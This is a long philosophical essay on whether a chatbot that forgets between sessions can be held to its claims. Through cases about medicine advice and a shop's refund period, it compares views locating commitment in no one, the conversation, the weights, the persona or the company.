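# Whether a chatbot that forgets each conversation can be held to what it said

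## What a commitment is and what a chatbot forgets

Whether anyone is answerable for what a chatbot said in an earlier conversation is a question in the philosophy of language, with some bearing on consumer law and on how people use AI for advice. When a person claims something, others can later ask for reasons, point out a mistake, or complain that they relied on the claim. Philosophers call the responsibility the speaker takes on an assertoric commitment, after "assertion", their word for claiming that something is so. A chatbot, however, usually starts each new conversation with no trace of earlier ones, so a user who returns on Thursday to complain about Monday's answer seems to be complaining to somebody who was not there.

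There are five competing answers to who or what a chatbot's statement commits. It may be no one. It may be the single conversation, for as long as it lasts. It may be the model's weights, the fixed numbers that training produces and that every running copy shares. It may be the persona, the character that training gives an assistant and that appears across conversations. Or it may be the company that offers the chatbot to the public.

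### Two cases

On Monday, a user asks a general-purpose assistant whether two medicines are safe to take together. The assistant says they are, and the user starts taking both. On Thursday, the user asks again in a new session, which is a single conversation with its own text history. This time the assistant says the two are not safe together, and it does not mention Monday's answer. The company that trained the model also runs the assistant.

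In the other case, a shop is what the industry calls the deployer: it runs a chatbot on its website using a model that a different firm trained. A customer asks the chatbot how long she has to return a pair of boots, reads that the refund period is 60 days, and buys them. Some weeks later, in a new session, the chatbot gives the period as 30 days.

Both chatbots make their claims without hedging. A speaker who adds "probably" or "I think" takes on less commitment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* notes, so a chatbot that had hedged on Monday could be held to less.

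### What a speaker takes on

In 1970 the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin described conversations as games in which each party has a "commitment store", a running list of propositions that could be kept on a sheet of paper. Parties add propositions by making claims and remove them by withdrawing those claims, and the rules of the game specify which moves have which effect. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton asks whether commitment is a state of mind or something inferred from what a person says and does, and he reads Hamblin as taking the second view. The distinction matters for a speaker without memory, because a state of mind may well disappear with the memory, but a written entry stays until someone crosses it out.

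*Commitment Accounts of Assertion* (Shapiro, 2018) restates the American philosopher Robert Brandom's view that an entry on the list has two effects, both of which last until the speaker retracts. First, the speaker must respond to appropriate challenges by citing grounds, showing that the challenge fails, or retracting. Second, hearers may repeat the claim and, if challenged, reply that the speaker said so, which passes the job of justifying it back to the speaker. Suppose the user in the medicines case tells a sister that the two are safe together, and the sister asks why. The user can reply, "The assistant told me," but this only works if there is somebody to pass the job back to.

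On an older view, from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, anyone who asserts something becomes liable to a penalty if it is false, at the least a damaged reputation. Shapiro thinks this leaves something out. A detective who offers to eat his hat if Smith is innocent has accepted a penalty, but when asked for evidence he can tell people to wait and see, which would not be enough if he had asserted that Smith is guilty. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, therefore includes both elements in commitment. The speaker is open to criticism if the claim is false and has to defend it against legitimate challenges.

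Here, an assertoric commitment has four parts. Whoever makes a claim takes on duties to defend it if challenged, to withdraw it if refuted, not to contradict it, and to answer for it if others relied on it. Philosophers agree more about some of these duties than others. The philosopher John MacFarlane (2005), writing on whether truth can be relative, thinks everyone should accept the duty to withdraw. If a speaker kept admitting that her claims were untrue but stood by them anyway, we would soon stop treating them as assertions. MacFarlane is less sure about the duty to defend. He suspects that Brandom has generalized from academic seminars, since a person who ignores good objections is arguably still making assertions, even if she does it poorly. His example for reliance is a tip about a celebrity's talk at a nearby university. You cancel appointments and travel there, but there is no talk.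 You expect an apology, and you would be shocked to hear that you had acted on the tip at your own risk. The duty of consistency comes from Hamblin. Marsili accepts it but leaves it out of his definition because he thinks anyone who has the other duties already has this one.

The medicines case involves all four parts of a commitment. If someone is committed to Monday's answer, they owe the user grounds for it or a retraction, should not say the opposite on Thursday while the first claim stands, and must answer for the three days the user spent taking the pills.

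### Keeping score

Hamblin's sheet of paper is similar to the conversational score described by Lewis (1979) in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, which compares a conversation to a baseball game. A baseball score, in his broad sense, includes each team's runs, the inning and which half of it, and the strikes, balls and outs. What counts as correct play depends on the score, and the score changes by rule as play goes on. A conversation's score includes such things as what the parties take for granted and which courses of action are permissible. Antonsen (2018), in *Scorekeeping*, proposes a model of the score that includes commitments, in which a speaker who asserts something both offers it as shared information and becomes committed to it.

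Lewis also asked what determines the score, a question that bears directly on forgetting. One possibility is that the rules and the history of play settle it, regardless of what anybody thinks. Another is that the score is whatever some scoreboard shows, whether that is the lights at the ground, the tally in the umpire's head, or the tallies in many people's heads so far as they agree. For conversation, he leaned towards a middle view, in which the score is what the parties' mental scoreboards register, and a mental scoreboard is whatever in them keeps track of the score roughly as the rules require.

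If history determines the score, Monday's claim about the medicines still counts on Thursday, no matter who remembers it. If the score includes only what the two tallies agree on, the claim no longer counts, because it is in the user's tally but not the chatbot's. Both answers assume that Thursday's conversation belongs to the same game as Monday's, which is open to question. A new baseball game starts at zero, but human acquaintances do not start over each time they meet. A pharmacist who called the combination safe on Monday could not plead on Thursday that this was a new conversation.

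In one of Lewis's examples, a master tells a slave what is permissible. If the master's statement would otherwise be false, what is permissible changes, within limits, to make it true. Similarly, a shop manager who tells a customer that she has 60 days for a refund may give her 60 days by saying so. Whether a chatbot's statement can do this depends on what authority the shop has given it. The refund case is therefore partly about something close to a promise. The medicines case is about standing behind a fact, because saying that two medicines are safe together can't make them safe.

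### How a chat service produces a reply

Training sets a language model's weights, and conversation does not change them. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) describes chatbots in use as functions with fixed parameters.

When a user sends a message, the service builds one text from the conversation so far and the new message, usually preceded by instructions from the deployer. An instance, which is one running copy of the model, uses this text to calculate how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. The service picks one, normally with some randomness, which is one reason the same question can get different answers. It adds its pick to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The reply goes to the user's screen and into the transcript, and the computation stops.

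The whole procedure runs again with the next message. The service supplies the entire conversation, including the chatbot's own earlier replies, and may use a different machine. Many services keep some intermediate results between turns to save effort, but they could rebuild those from the text. So even in the middle of Monday's session, the model has its earlier claim only as text that arrives with each turn, alongside the user's words. If the user asks "are you sure?", the model computes a new answer from a transcript in which the claim appears under the chatbot's name. A model can take in only so much text at once, and Natangelo observes that when a conversation outgrows this limit, its oldest parts drop out, whether or not they mattered.

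A new session starts without the old transcript, so the text the model receives on Thursday doesn't include Monday's sentence about the medicines. The model's weights contain no record of it either. The exception is a product with persistent memory, which stores material from earlier sessions and inserts it into later ones.

"Forgetting" is a loose word here. A person who forgets has lost a memory, but the model had no memory of Monday's conversation to lose, because the conversation never changed the model. The conversation itself is usually still saved in the user's chat history, and probably on the company's servers. If the user reopens Monday's chat on Thursday instead of starting a new one, the service supplies the old text again, and the chatbot can discuss its claim about the medicines as if no time had passed.

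### The argument from forgetting

The case for thinking that nobody is committed on Thursday runs like this:

1. A commitment lasts only as long as its bearer: whoever or whatever made the claim and can still answer for it.
2. The only thing that made Monday's claim was the instance at work on Monday's session.
3. By Thursday that instance is gone or, if in some sense it is still there, it recalls nothing of Monday.
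4. So by Thursday no one is committed to Monday's claim.

Premise 3 covers two cases. If the instance is gone, the conclusion follows at once. If it is still there but recalls nothing, the conclusion follows only if "can still answer for it" in premise 1 includes remembering it. Nothing in the accounts of commitment above makes memory a condition, though a duty to give one's reasons does seem pointless when the party that has it cannot know what it said, let alone why. On Shapiro's description, the speaker's obligations stay in force until the speaker retracts, and forgetting a claim does not retract it.

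Premise 3 also depends on what sort of thing an AI system is. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) distinguish the system as an abstract mathematical structure, which has no location and no beginning in time, from its physical implementation in chips and wires. A run of computation on Monday afternoon can be over by Thursday, while an abstract structure cannot end. But it is hard to see how an abstract structure could apologize or make amends either.

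People who hold that no one is committed accept the argument's conclusion. The more radical among them do not need the argument, since they think there was no commitment on Monday either. Everyone else has to reject some part of it. Those who locate the commitment in the conversation deny premise 2. They think the speaker was the whole conversation, which may have passed through several instances and lasts as long as somebody can continue it. But a fresh session does not continue it, so a user who opens one on Thursday is no better off on this view than under the original argument.

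Those who pick the weights also deny premise 2, because the same weights produced both answers and are still in use on Thursday. But the weights keep no record of Monday's conversation, so these philosophers must also deny that the bearer of a commitment has to remember it. The same goes for anyone who picks the persona. Those who pick the company can deal with the premises most easily. They say that the shop made the refund claim through its chatbot, much as a firm makes claims through a spokesperson. The shop is still in business when the customer returns, so on their view it doesn't matter whether the instance survives.

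### Bearer, record and acknowledgement

Much of the argument's appeal comes from confusing three things that don't always occur together. The first is the bearer of the commitment, meaning whoever is committed. The second is the record of what was said, such as a transcript, a saved memory or a hearer's recollection. The third is acknowledgement, in which the speaker treats an earlier claim as its own by standing by it or withdrawing it.

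Among people, a record of a claim, a bearer who has to defend it, and the bearer's acknowledgment of it usually occur together, but not always. A letter from someone long dead records claims that no living person has to defend. A man who denies a remark that a whole dinner table heard is still its bearer, and there is an excellent record of it, but he refuses to acknowledge it. Someone can also acknowledge a remark that no one else remembers.

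On Thursday the chatbot has no access to the record of Monday's conversation, so it cannot withdraw its claim about the medicines unless something in its text mentions that claim. This is a defect in a source of advice, and it explains why the user feels that there is nobody to complain to, but it does not settle who or what bears the commitment. The user can repair the defect by pasting Monday's answer into Thursday's session, and the chatbot may well apologize for it. That apology would not show that the chatbot bore the commitment all along, because the chatbot might also apologize for a pasted sentence that no chatbot ever produced. In the refund case, the shop has the best claim to be the bearer, and it may have the whole exchange in its logs while the chatbot that the customer is talking to has none of it and cannot acknowledge what was said.

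All of this assumes that a chatbot's words can carry some commitment at least within a session. Chatbots' behaviour gives this some support, since a chatbot challenged on a claim will usually give grounds for it or take it back, as Brandom's account requires of a speaker. There is disagreement over whether this amounts to being committed or only to producing the sentences that committed speakers produce. Cappelen and Dever examine how theories of human assertion and commitment apply to AI, and some philosophers doubt that chatbots assert anything at all. If those doubters are right, and no person or company speaks through the chatbot either, then Monday's answer never committed anyone, and starting a new session on Thursday did not erase a commitment.

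## The view that no one is committed

Most reasons for doubting that chatbots assert anything have nothing to do with forgetting. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) sort the objections into four groups: chatbots do not understand their own sentences, they have no beliefs or intentions, they cannot work out what their hearers think, and they do not stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion. A lack of understanding or belief would count just as much against a chatbot with a perfect memory. Time matters for the objection about norms because norms bind a speaker partly through what happens to the speaker afterwards, so it matters whether the speaker is still around when a claim turns out to be false.

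### Whether users can sanction a chatbot

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) hold that an entity can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the agents it deals with can sanction it. They argue that a raw language model, trained only to continue text, doesn't meet the first requirement. Further training for accuracy may give a model's outputs that function, but in their view it doesn't make the model something anyone can sanction.

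A "sanction" here can be informal. On Williams and Bayne's summary, it requires that hearers track the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this tracking, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn think that users can track a chatbot's credibility, and that some chatbots may have the required sensitivity because people's ratings of a model's answers shape it during training. But they deny that losing credibility is bad for any current chatbot.

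To show why this last condition matters, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its accuracy and it responds to them, yet it seems wrong to say that it asserts anything or that pressing the button punishes it. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings, for a loss of credibility to be bad for it. They see little reason to think that either is true of current chatbots.

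Although these conditions do not mention time, each requires something to last, because speakers gain and lose credibility over many exchanges. On the hearer's side, a user who gets opposite answers on Monday and Thursday can think less of the assistant, but this lower opinion is of the product of that name, not of Monday's session, which will not turn up again unless the user reopens it.

Sensitivity also lasts only indirectly. The chatbot can respond to a user's doubt on Monday, but Thursday's session has no record of it. The effects of training last, but they come from people who rated other answers to other questions. The user can press thumbs-down, and the company may use that rating in a later round of training, but this makes the assistant look rather like the thermometer.

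Losing credibility harms a speaker mostly later, when people it has let down stop believing it. Even if Butlin and Viebahn are wrong and Monday's instance did care about something, the user's distrust on Thursday comes too late to harm that instance if it no longer exists. The instance that receives the complaint on Thursday is not the one that made the claim.

So across sessions, different things meet the different conditions. Users track a product, training changes the weights, and the company loses customers when credibility falls. With a pharmacist, one person meets all the conditions. This is the sceptic's best argument from persistence, and it goes further than Butlin and Viebahn's own, since it would still apply to chatbots that had interests, provided those interests ended with the session. But lasting longer would not be enough by itself, because a chatbot that remembered every conversation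 but cared about nothing would still fail Butlin and Viebahn's test.

### Consequences for whom?

David Schlangen, a computational linguist at the University of Potsdam, reaches the same conclusion by arguing that assertion requires personhood and that language models lack it. In the slides of a keynote lecture, *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?* (2025), he connects assertion to personhood through commitment. He holds that a commitment exists only if breaking it can have consequences for the speaker, which can range from mild annoyance to prison. He repeats the argument in *Wer spricht da?* ("Who is speaking there?", 2026).

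Part of his case against chatbots is that they lead people to confuse types with tokens. The word "banana" contains one vowel if we count types and three if we count tokens, because the letter "a" occurs three times. A human being exists once, maintains herself, and cannot be brought back after she dies. But when we count chatbots, it is unclear whether we are counting types or tokens. Other people maintain them, and a backup can restore whatever is lost.

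In the medicines case, the confusion affects the word "you" in the user's complaint on Thursday, "You told me they were safe." It could mean Monday's session, which is a token, or the assistant in general, which is a type. Monday's session made the claim, but it has ended. The assistant in general is still in use, but the only obvious way to punish it is to retrain it, which would also change many conversations unrelated to medicines. If the company kept a copy of the old weights, it could even reverse the punishment.

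Schlangen considers whether it would help to give a model a name, such as Claude, so that people can stop using it if it gives bad replies, or its maker can retrain it. He grants that this provides a semblance of accountability, but "only in aggregate". That seems right, although human reputations are aggregates too. A pharmacist may lose customers over a run of mistakes, no one of which would have driven them away. But a customer can also go back to the pharmacist about one particular mistake, and a chatbot's losing users does not resolve one user's complaint about one claim.

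His premise about consequences is easier to attack. Suppose a fellow passenger wrongly tells you that your train stops at Oxford, then gets off at the next station. You will never see her again, and nothing will happen to her, but surely she committed herself. Schlangen can reply that consequences were at least possible, because you might have run into her later. The user can likewise return to Monday's session by reopening the chat, but nothing the user does then will make the session any worse off. So Schlangen's argument, like Butlin and Viebahn's, depends heavily on the chatbot's having nothing to lose.

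*Words Without Consequence*, an essay in *The Atlantic* by MIT professor Deb Roy (2026), gives persistence a larger role. In a passage quoted by MIT News, Roy writes that social sanctions, legal penalties and damage to reputation presuppose "a continuous agent whose future can be made worse by what they say". Roy finds no such agent in a language model. On this view, speech binds people because it accumulates over one life, so others can hold Monday's careless remark against the speaker on Thursday. But Roy requires both that the agent continue and that its future be able to get worse. Giving a chatbot a record of its earlier conversations might help with the first condition but would not help with the second.

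Schlangen uses the term assertion′ for what chatbots do. An assertion′ can change what a hearer believes, but the hearer has no speaker's commitment to fall back on. When the user's sister asks why the two medicines are safe together, the user can answer "The assistant told me", but this doesn't pass the job of justifying the claim to anyone else, so the user is left "holding the buck", as Schlangen puts it.

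One of his suggestions for reducing the harm is to settle claims as soon as possible. A claim like "This is the correct solution" does less damage if the user soon tests it. If a chatbot supplies a spreadsheet formula and the user tries it at once, she will see any failure while the session is still open, and may have nothing left to complain about on Thursday. But a bad combination of medicines can take days to show its effects, and a customer may not find out whether she really had 60 days to return the boots until she tries to return them. The sceptic's argument matters most for claims like these, which people cannot check before the conversation ends.

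### Make-believe speakers

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) tries to explain why so many sensible people talk to chatbots as if somebody were there to make a claim, even if nobody is. According to the leading theories, meaning depends on a speaker's intentions, social conventions or the right causal links with the world. Mallory thinks that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless by these standards, but meaningful in a game of make-believe where users imagine that a character is speaking.

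The idea comes from the philosopher Kendall Walton (not the Walton who wrote on Hamblin). In a child's game, a doll is a prop, and what happens to the doll determines what the players should imagine about a baby. We sometimes care about the imagined story itself, but we can also use make-believe to learn about real things. For example, someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot wants to help you find it on a map, and neither of you has to believe that Italy is a boot. Mallory thinks that much of our use of chatbots is make-believe of this second kind.

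Mallory's main example is ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, which played a psychotherapist called DOCTOR. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build it, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory compares her to a theatregoer who cries at a character's death, and points out that if she had really believed she had met a new form of intelligent life, she would presumably have had qualms about switching it off at night. The philosopher Jonathan Birch regards users' feeling that they are returning to the same conversation partner as an illusion, but on Mallory's account they may just be playing along.

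People can learn about the real world from the game. According to Mallory, "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false because Siri doesn't say anything, but a listener can still learn when the film starts. Similarly, the user comes away from Monday's game with a real belief about two real medicines, and acts on it until Thursday.

Whether the assistant's commitment also lasts until Thursday depends on which game of make-believe the user plays then. Mallory notes that the characters of Siri and another chatbot, Kuki, have stayed the same while their software has changed, as fictional characters can. A user may therefore treat Thursday's session as the next episode, in which the same assistant contradicts what it said on Monday. Arthur Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a war wound in the shoulder in one novel and in the leg in the next, and readers still treat him as one character.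 But a user could instead imagine a new character in each session. Either way the commitment is make-believe, and a fictional character such as Watson owes no one an explanation for an inconsistency, although his author might.

So the user can take a real belief away from the make-believe, but the chatbot's responsibility exists only within it. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) find a similar imbalance in *Chatbot apologies*. They accept, for the sake of argument, that make-believe can explain how we use a chatbot's claims, since treating its words as a claim directs our attention to the world, but treating "I'm sorry" as an apology only lets us imagine things about the chatbot. They also draw on the philosopher Nick Smith, who holds that in the fullest kind of apology a wrongdoer commits to reform and shows it over a lifetime. The user who complains on Thursday may get a well-worded apology,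 but it will not bind whatever answers next week.

Mallory applies the same account to pocket calculators. He regards advanced chatbots as more convincing characters than calculators, much as modern video-game characters are more convincing than Pac-Man. Williams and Bayne object that chatbots are also closer than calculators to actually being speakers.

### Commitment by degrees

Williams and Bayne, philosophers at Monash University in Australia, think that the case against chatbot assertion proves less than it seems to. A toddler who is asked what she did today may answer, "Zoo!" It is hard to say whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She may only partly understand the word, she has a limited idea of what her listener knows, and she doesn't care about her reputation for accuracy. Williams and Bayne would call her answer a proto-assertion, which has only some of the features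 of assertion, or has them only in part.

Williams and Bayne place chatbots in the same category, though with different strengths. Researchers have found patterns in some models' internal activity that track whether a statement is true. By altering these patterns, they can make a model treat false statements as true, which suggests something a little like belief. Butlin and Viebahn find that chatbots may meet two conditions out of three, and Williams and Bayne take this as a sign that chatbots are partly sanctionable. They don't have to include the recalibrating thermometer as well, since it cannot defend its readings or switch between stating, asking and pretending.

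Green and Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, think that asserting, like promising or betting, is something one either does or does not do. Even if assertion does come in degrees, Williams and Bayne do not say what happens to a partial commitment when the session ends.

The chatbot's commitment might be a weaker version of the whole commitment, like the one a speaker takes on by saying "probably". This does not help much, because a chatbot that has forgotten Monday's conversation by Thursday is no more able to carry out a weak duty to withdraw Monday's claim than a strong one.

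The four duties are better considered separately, since some are more likely to survive the forgetting than others. The duties to defend and to withdraw a claim might persist, but would have no effect until somebody supplies the record. Consistency survives only as a tendency. If the chatbot gives the same answer on Thursday as on Monday, which it often will, that is because its weights are the same, not because of what it said on Monday. The duty to answer for the user's reliance is the least likely to survive, since a chatbot has no means of its own to make amends on either day.

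The comparison with toddlers also becomes less favourable to chatbots over time. A carer may have to repeat "that's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros", but the child eventually learns, and until she does there are usually parents to answer for her. A user who corrects a chatbot on Monday may get a prompt retraction, then the same mistake on Thursday. Williams and Bayne consider chatbots partly sanctionable in part because they respond to correction, so they ought to say that a chatbot is much nearer to being a full asserter within a conversation than across conversations. For the user on Thursday, their view gives nearly the same result as the sceptic's.

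### The two cases and the people who relied on them

On the strict version of the view, Monday's answer about the medicines committed no one, so Thursday's answer did not break or withdraw a commitment. The user relied on the assistant much as one might rely on a faulty thermometer. The user can therefore complain that the product was bad, but not that somebody vouched for the combination and was wrong.

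The same reasoning implies that nobody told the customer she had 60 days to return her boots. This is much harder to accept, because she read it on the shop's own website. A sceptic about chatbots can avoid this result by treating the chatbot's words as a proxy assertion, a claim that the shop makes through the chatbot. Butlin and Viebahn allow that people can use AI systems in this way. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, observes that most writers use such proxies to fill the gap in responsibility, but thinks we cannot make sense of our dealings with chatbots without holding the chatbots themselves responsible. Accepting either proposal means giving up the claim that no one is committed.

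Anyone who holds this view has to accept that people act on what chatbots tell them and then find no one who must answer for it. This does not prove the view false, since there may really be no one. Schlangen treats it as a reason to change how chatbots talk, for instance by having them call themselves "this machine" instead of "I". He also suggests advising people to trust a chatbot as much as they would a conversation in a dream. That advice might protect the next person who asks about two medicines, but it would not help the user who has already taken them for three days, or the customer who kept her boots into the sixth week because she thought she had 60 days.

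## The view that the commitment ends with the conversation

A user who spots the mistake about the medicines on Monday, with the session still open, is much better off than one who spots it on Thursday. On Monday, the user can challenge the claim and get a reply from a system that has the claim in its text. Several philosophers of mind think that each conversation has its own separate party on the chatbot's side. They mostly want to know which things might have minds, and they say little about commitment. But if they are right, that party is an obvious candidate for whoever was committed on Monday, and Thursday's session was never committed to Monday's answer.

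### Four candidates

The philosopher David Chalmers says in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes him on the hundreds of emails he has received from people who think a new being has emerged from their chats. Chalmers can say what these people are talking to without deciding whether it has a mind. On his definition, a system has a "quasi-belief" if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, so even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment has a few. On Monday, then, something quasi-believes that the two medicines are safe together, and Chalmers's method is to identify it by ruling out other candidates.

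*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) lists his requirements. Whatever we are talking to should take in our messages and produce the replies, last through the conversation, and be a single system. Its beliefs and desires, or quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, should be coherent and should be the ones it appears to have.

Chalmers gives three reasons for denying that the user is talking to the model, the abstract function defined by the weights and the network's design. The model could exist without anyone running it. It stays the same throughout a conversation, while whatever the user is talking to seems to change. And it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single character fits it. The medicines case is a small example, since the same model gives opposite answers about the combination, "safe" on Monday and "unsafe" on Thursday.

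A hardware instance, a particular machine running the model, does at least exist in the world and do some work. But a service may send a user's first message to a machine in New York, the next to one in Texas and the third to one in California. So one machine might process only part of Monday's conversation while also handling parts of many strangers' conversations.

A virtual instance is the model as it runs on one conversation, regardless of which machines it runs on. The essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* explains the idea with Chalmers's example of an Amazon shopping cart. Computers in many places maintain the cart, but it is a single cart, and the things you put in it are still there when you look again. Chalmers objects to the view that the user is talking to a virtual instance because a service can switch models mid-conversation, for instance to pass a hard question to a slower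 model that reasons at length. The first model's virtual instance stops there, but the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.

The remaining candidate is the thread, a series of instances in which each is the successor of the one before. In the definition that Congdon quotes, one instance is the successor of another if the service routes the earlier one's conversational history to it "to serve as its conversational context". That history is the earlier instance's own context plus the latest input and output. Strictly, the members of a thread are "instance-slices", each of which is an instance while it handles one step of the conversation. An instance can be its own successor if the service sends it two steps in a row, and a successor can run a different model.

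If the user asks "are you sure?" a minute after Monday's answer, whatever computes the reply is a successor of whatever made the claim. Thursday's new session includes none of Monday's text, so no part of it is a successor of any part of Monday's session, and the two sessions are different threads.

Chalmers compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which a procedure splits office workers' memories. The "innie" knows only the office and the "outie" knows only life outside it, though they share a body. In this comparison, a model is like a body with millions of innies. Each worker is one person if a person is a body, but two if memories and other psychological links make a person. Chalmers leans towards the psychological view for both humans and AI, without claiming to settle the debate.

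The series also suggests how commitment might work for threads. If an innie promises a colleague a report by Friday, it would be unfair to blame the outie, who has never heard of the colleague or the report. But the innie returns to the office the next morning and still has to write it, whereas Monday's thread resumes only if the user reopens the chat.

### Birch's new doctor

Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversation partner is an illusion, even within a single conversation. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), he points out that ten steps of a conversation might run on ten implementations of a model in ten data centres. A partner who was there throughout would have to leap from one to the next, "always knowing in advance where your next prompt will be sent".

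This alone is only a reason not to identify the chatbot with a machine, and Chalmers agrees with that. Birch's more serious objection is that too little passes between the steps. Each step gets a transcript and may work out afresh what beliefs something with that history would have, but the model's internal states at one step do little to determine its states at the next. He compares this to seeing a doctor in the UK. When he was growing up, patients saw the same general practitioner every time, but now they see a different one at each appointment, and only the notes carry over. No patient would accept a doctor's offer to solve this by writing full transcripts so that whoever reads them next counts as the same doctor.

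The analogy between a turn of a chat and an appointment with a new doctor works at least as well for commitment. If one doctor wrongly tells a patient on Monday that two medicines are safe together, a different doctor who reads the notes on Thursday ought to correct the mistake, but she didn't make it and hasn't gone back on her word. If every turn is like a new appointment, then a user who asks "are you sure?" a minute later is already asking someone new, and any commitment would end with the reply that created it.

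Defenders of this view answer Birch with Derek Parfit's account of personal identity. Parfit distinguished psychological connectedness, meaning direct links such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention, from continuity, meaning overlapping chains of those links. A woman of eighty may remember nothing of being ten, but she is continuous with that child if she remembers being forty and at forty she remembered being ten. Parfit thought that these links are what matters in survival, whatever causes them. On his view, if a machine destroyed your body on Earth and built an exact replica on Mars, you would keep what matters. If so, moving a chatbot's processing from Virginia to Texas between messages should be harmless too.

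*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* also argues that the doctor analogy is unfair. Two doctors who read the same notes have different brains and pasts, and one may be less alert than the other. A model has only its weights and its text. The cases would be parallel only if the second doctor had the first one's exact brain state and history of experience, and then it would be much less clear that the patient had a new doctor. Keeling and Street (2026) make nearly the same reply in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*.

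To address the fact that the model's next states are open, the essay describes someone who lists what they might do next, with a 50% chance of eating a pizza, 20% of playing with the dog, 10% of going for a walk and so on, and then chooses at random. If the walk comes up, nobody would conclude that a different person went out. This seems a good answer to Birch's worry about randomness, since the same person set the options and their chances and then carried one out.

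But the comparison with an exact copy of a doctor works only when the same model handles every step. Keeling and Street admit that Birch could point to conversations in which the service switches models, and argue that the lasting partner is illusory in those chats even if it is real in others. To avoid this, they locate the chatbot's character in the conversation instead of in any model. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they count something as having beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour better than lower-level descriptions can. Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*, fails this test because physics already predicts everything the ball does. If a second castaway independently predicted Wilson's moods, the two men would have no reason to agree. With a chatbot, two people who predict whether it will refuse a request can check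 their predictions by making the request.

On this account, a character can survive a change of model if the new model carries on in much the same way. Keeling and Street mention the Dread Pirate Roberts of *The Princess Bride*, a role that passes from one man to another. They present their case as plausible, but it depends on Dennett's theory, which they do not try to prove. They argue only for continuity within a chat, though their example also suggests a character that outlasts any one conversation, since the pirate keeps his name and reputation from voyage to voyage.

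### When the model changes halfway

Beckmann and Butlin agree with Chalmers against Birch, but defend the virtual instance, which Chalmers rejected. They think that far more than a transcript connects one step to the next.

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes and caches "keys", which work like index entries, and "values", which hold the indexed information. When it reaches a later token, it computes "queries", compares them with the stored keys, and draws on the values whose keys match best. This process, called attention, lets later steps use the results of earlier computation as well as the words themselves. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, can draw on 64,000 links to earlier positions at the 101st token (80 layers × 8 sets of keys and values per layer × 100 earlier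 tokens). Each link carries 128 numbers.

Some of the information the links carry resembles an intention. Researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A pattern representing "rabbit" was active inside the model before it began the second line, and attention carried that pattern forward as the model wrote towards the rhyme.

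Suppose the service switches models after "His hunger". The new model cannot use the old cache, because only the weights that computed its keys and values can use them. It has to build its own cache from the transcript, which contains the two words but not the first model's plan, so it might finish with "grew into a lifelong habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation with two models probably hosts two minds in succession, whereas Chalmers finds a single thread. If the service changes the machine but keeps the model, it usually rebuilds the cache too, but the same weights reading the same text produce almost exactly the same states. Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether this restores the same virtual instance or starts a new one, and they argue that two views based on personas are also strong candidates.

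The disagreement matters if the user's "are you sure?" goes to a different model from the one that called the medicines safe. On Chalmers's view, the party that made the claim now has to defend it. On Beckmann and Butlin's view, the question goes to a newcomer that has read the transcript, like the second doctor in Birch's example. It would be strange if a switch the user may not notice could leave them without the party that owed them an answer.

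Beckmann and Butlin give good evidence that a change of model disrupts mental states. But a commitment store in Hamblin's sense is a list of what a party has put forward, and that list survives the change. The old model's unspoken plans are lost, along with whatever led it to call the medicines safe. People often defend a claim with better grounds than they first had, so this loss matters less than it might seem. For commitment, then, the thread looks like the better choice.

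Congdon doubts that threads exist at this scale. In principle, two models could take turns producing single tokens, and he expects the result would still make sense, though he has not tried it. He concludes that threads, if they exist, exist only token by token. That may be true of minds, but it cannot be true of commitment, because claiming that two medicines are safe together takes more than one token, and whoever makes the claim has to last at least as long as the sentence.

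### Beliefs that fit one conversation

If the bearer can be larger than a single model's part in a chat, its size also needs an upper limit. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman propose a way to find one in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). They start from interpretationism, the general theory behind Keeling and Street's argument, which holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. As Beckmann and Butlin summarize the argument, we should look for something whose behaviour a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires can predict, without dividing the system more finely than necessary. A whole model doesn't qualify because its behaviour varies too much between conversations, and a single reply is too small if the same beliefs also predict the next one. The best candidate is therefore an agent about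 the size of a conversation.

If we assume the assistant believes the two medicines are safe together, we can predict much of what it will say in Monday's session. For example, if the user asks whether to take them at the same meal, it will probably say that this is fine. But the assumption doesn't help us predict Thursday's session, where the assistant says the opposite. A single agent changing its mind between sessions may not explain the difference, because the service may be giving both answers to different users at the same moment.

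The argument for treating each conversation as a separate believer is weaker when the model always gives the same answer. If the chatbot names Paris as the capital of France in every conversation, assuming one believer predicts its answers as well as assuming a million, so anyone who wants to avoid needless divisions should assume only one. Under interpretationism, then, each conversation has its own beliefs mainly about matters on which conversations differ, including whatever the user has told the chatbot.

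### What a thread would owe

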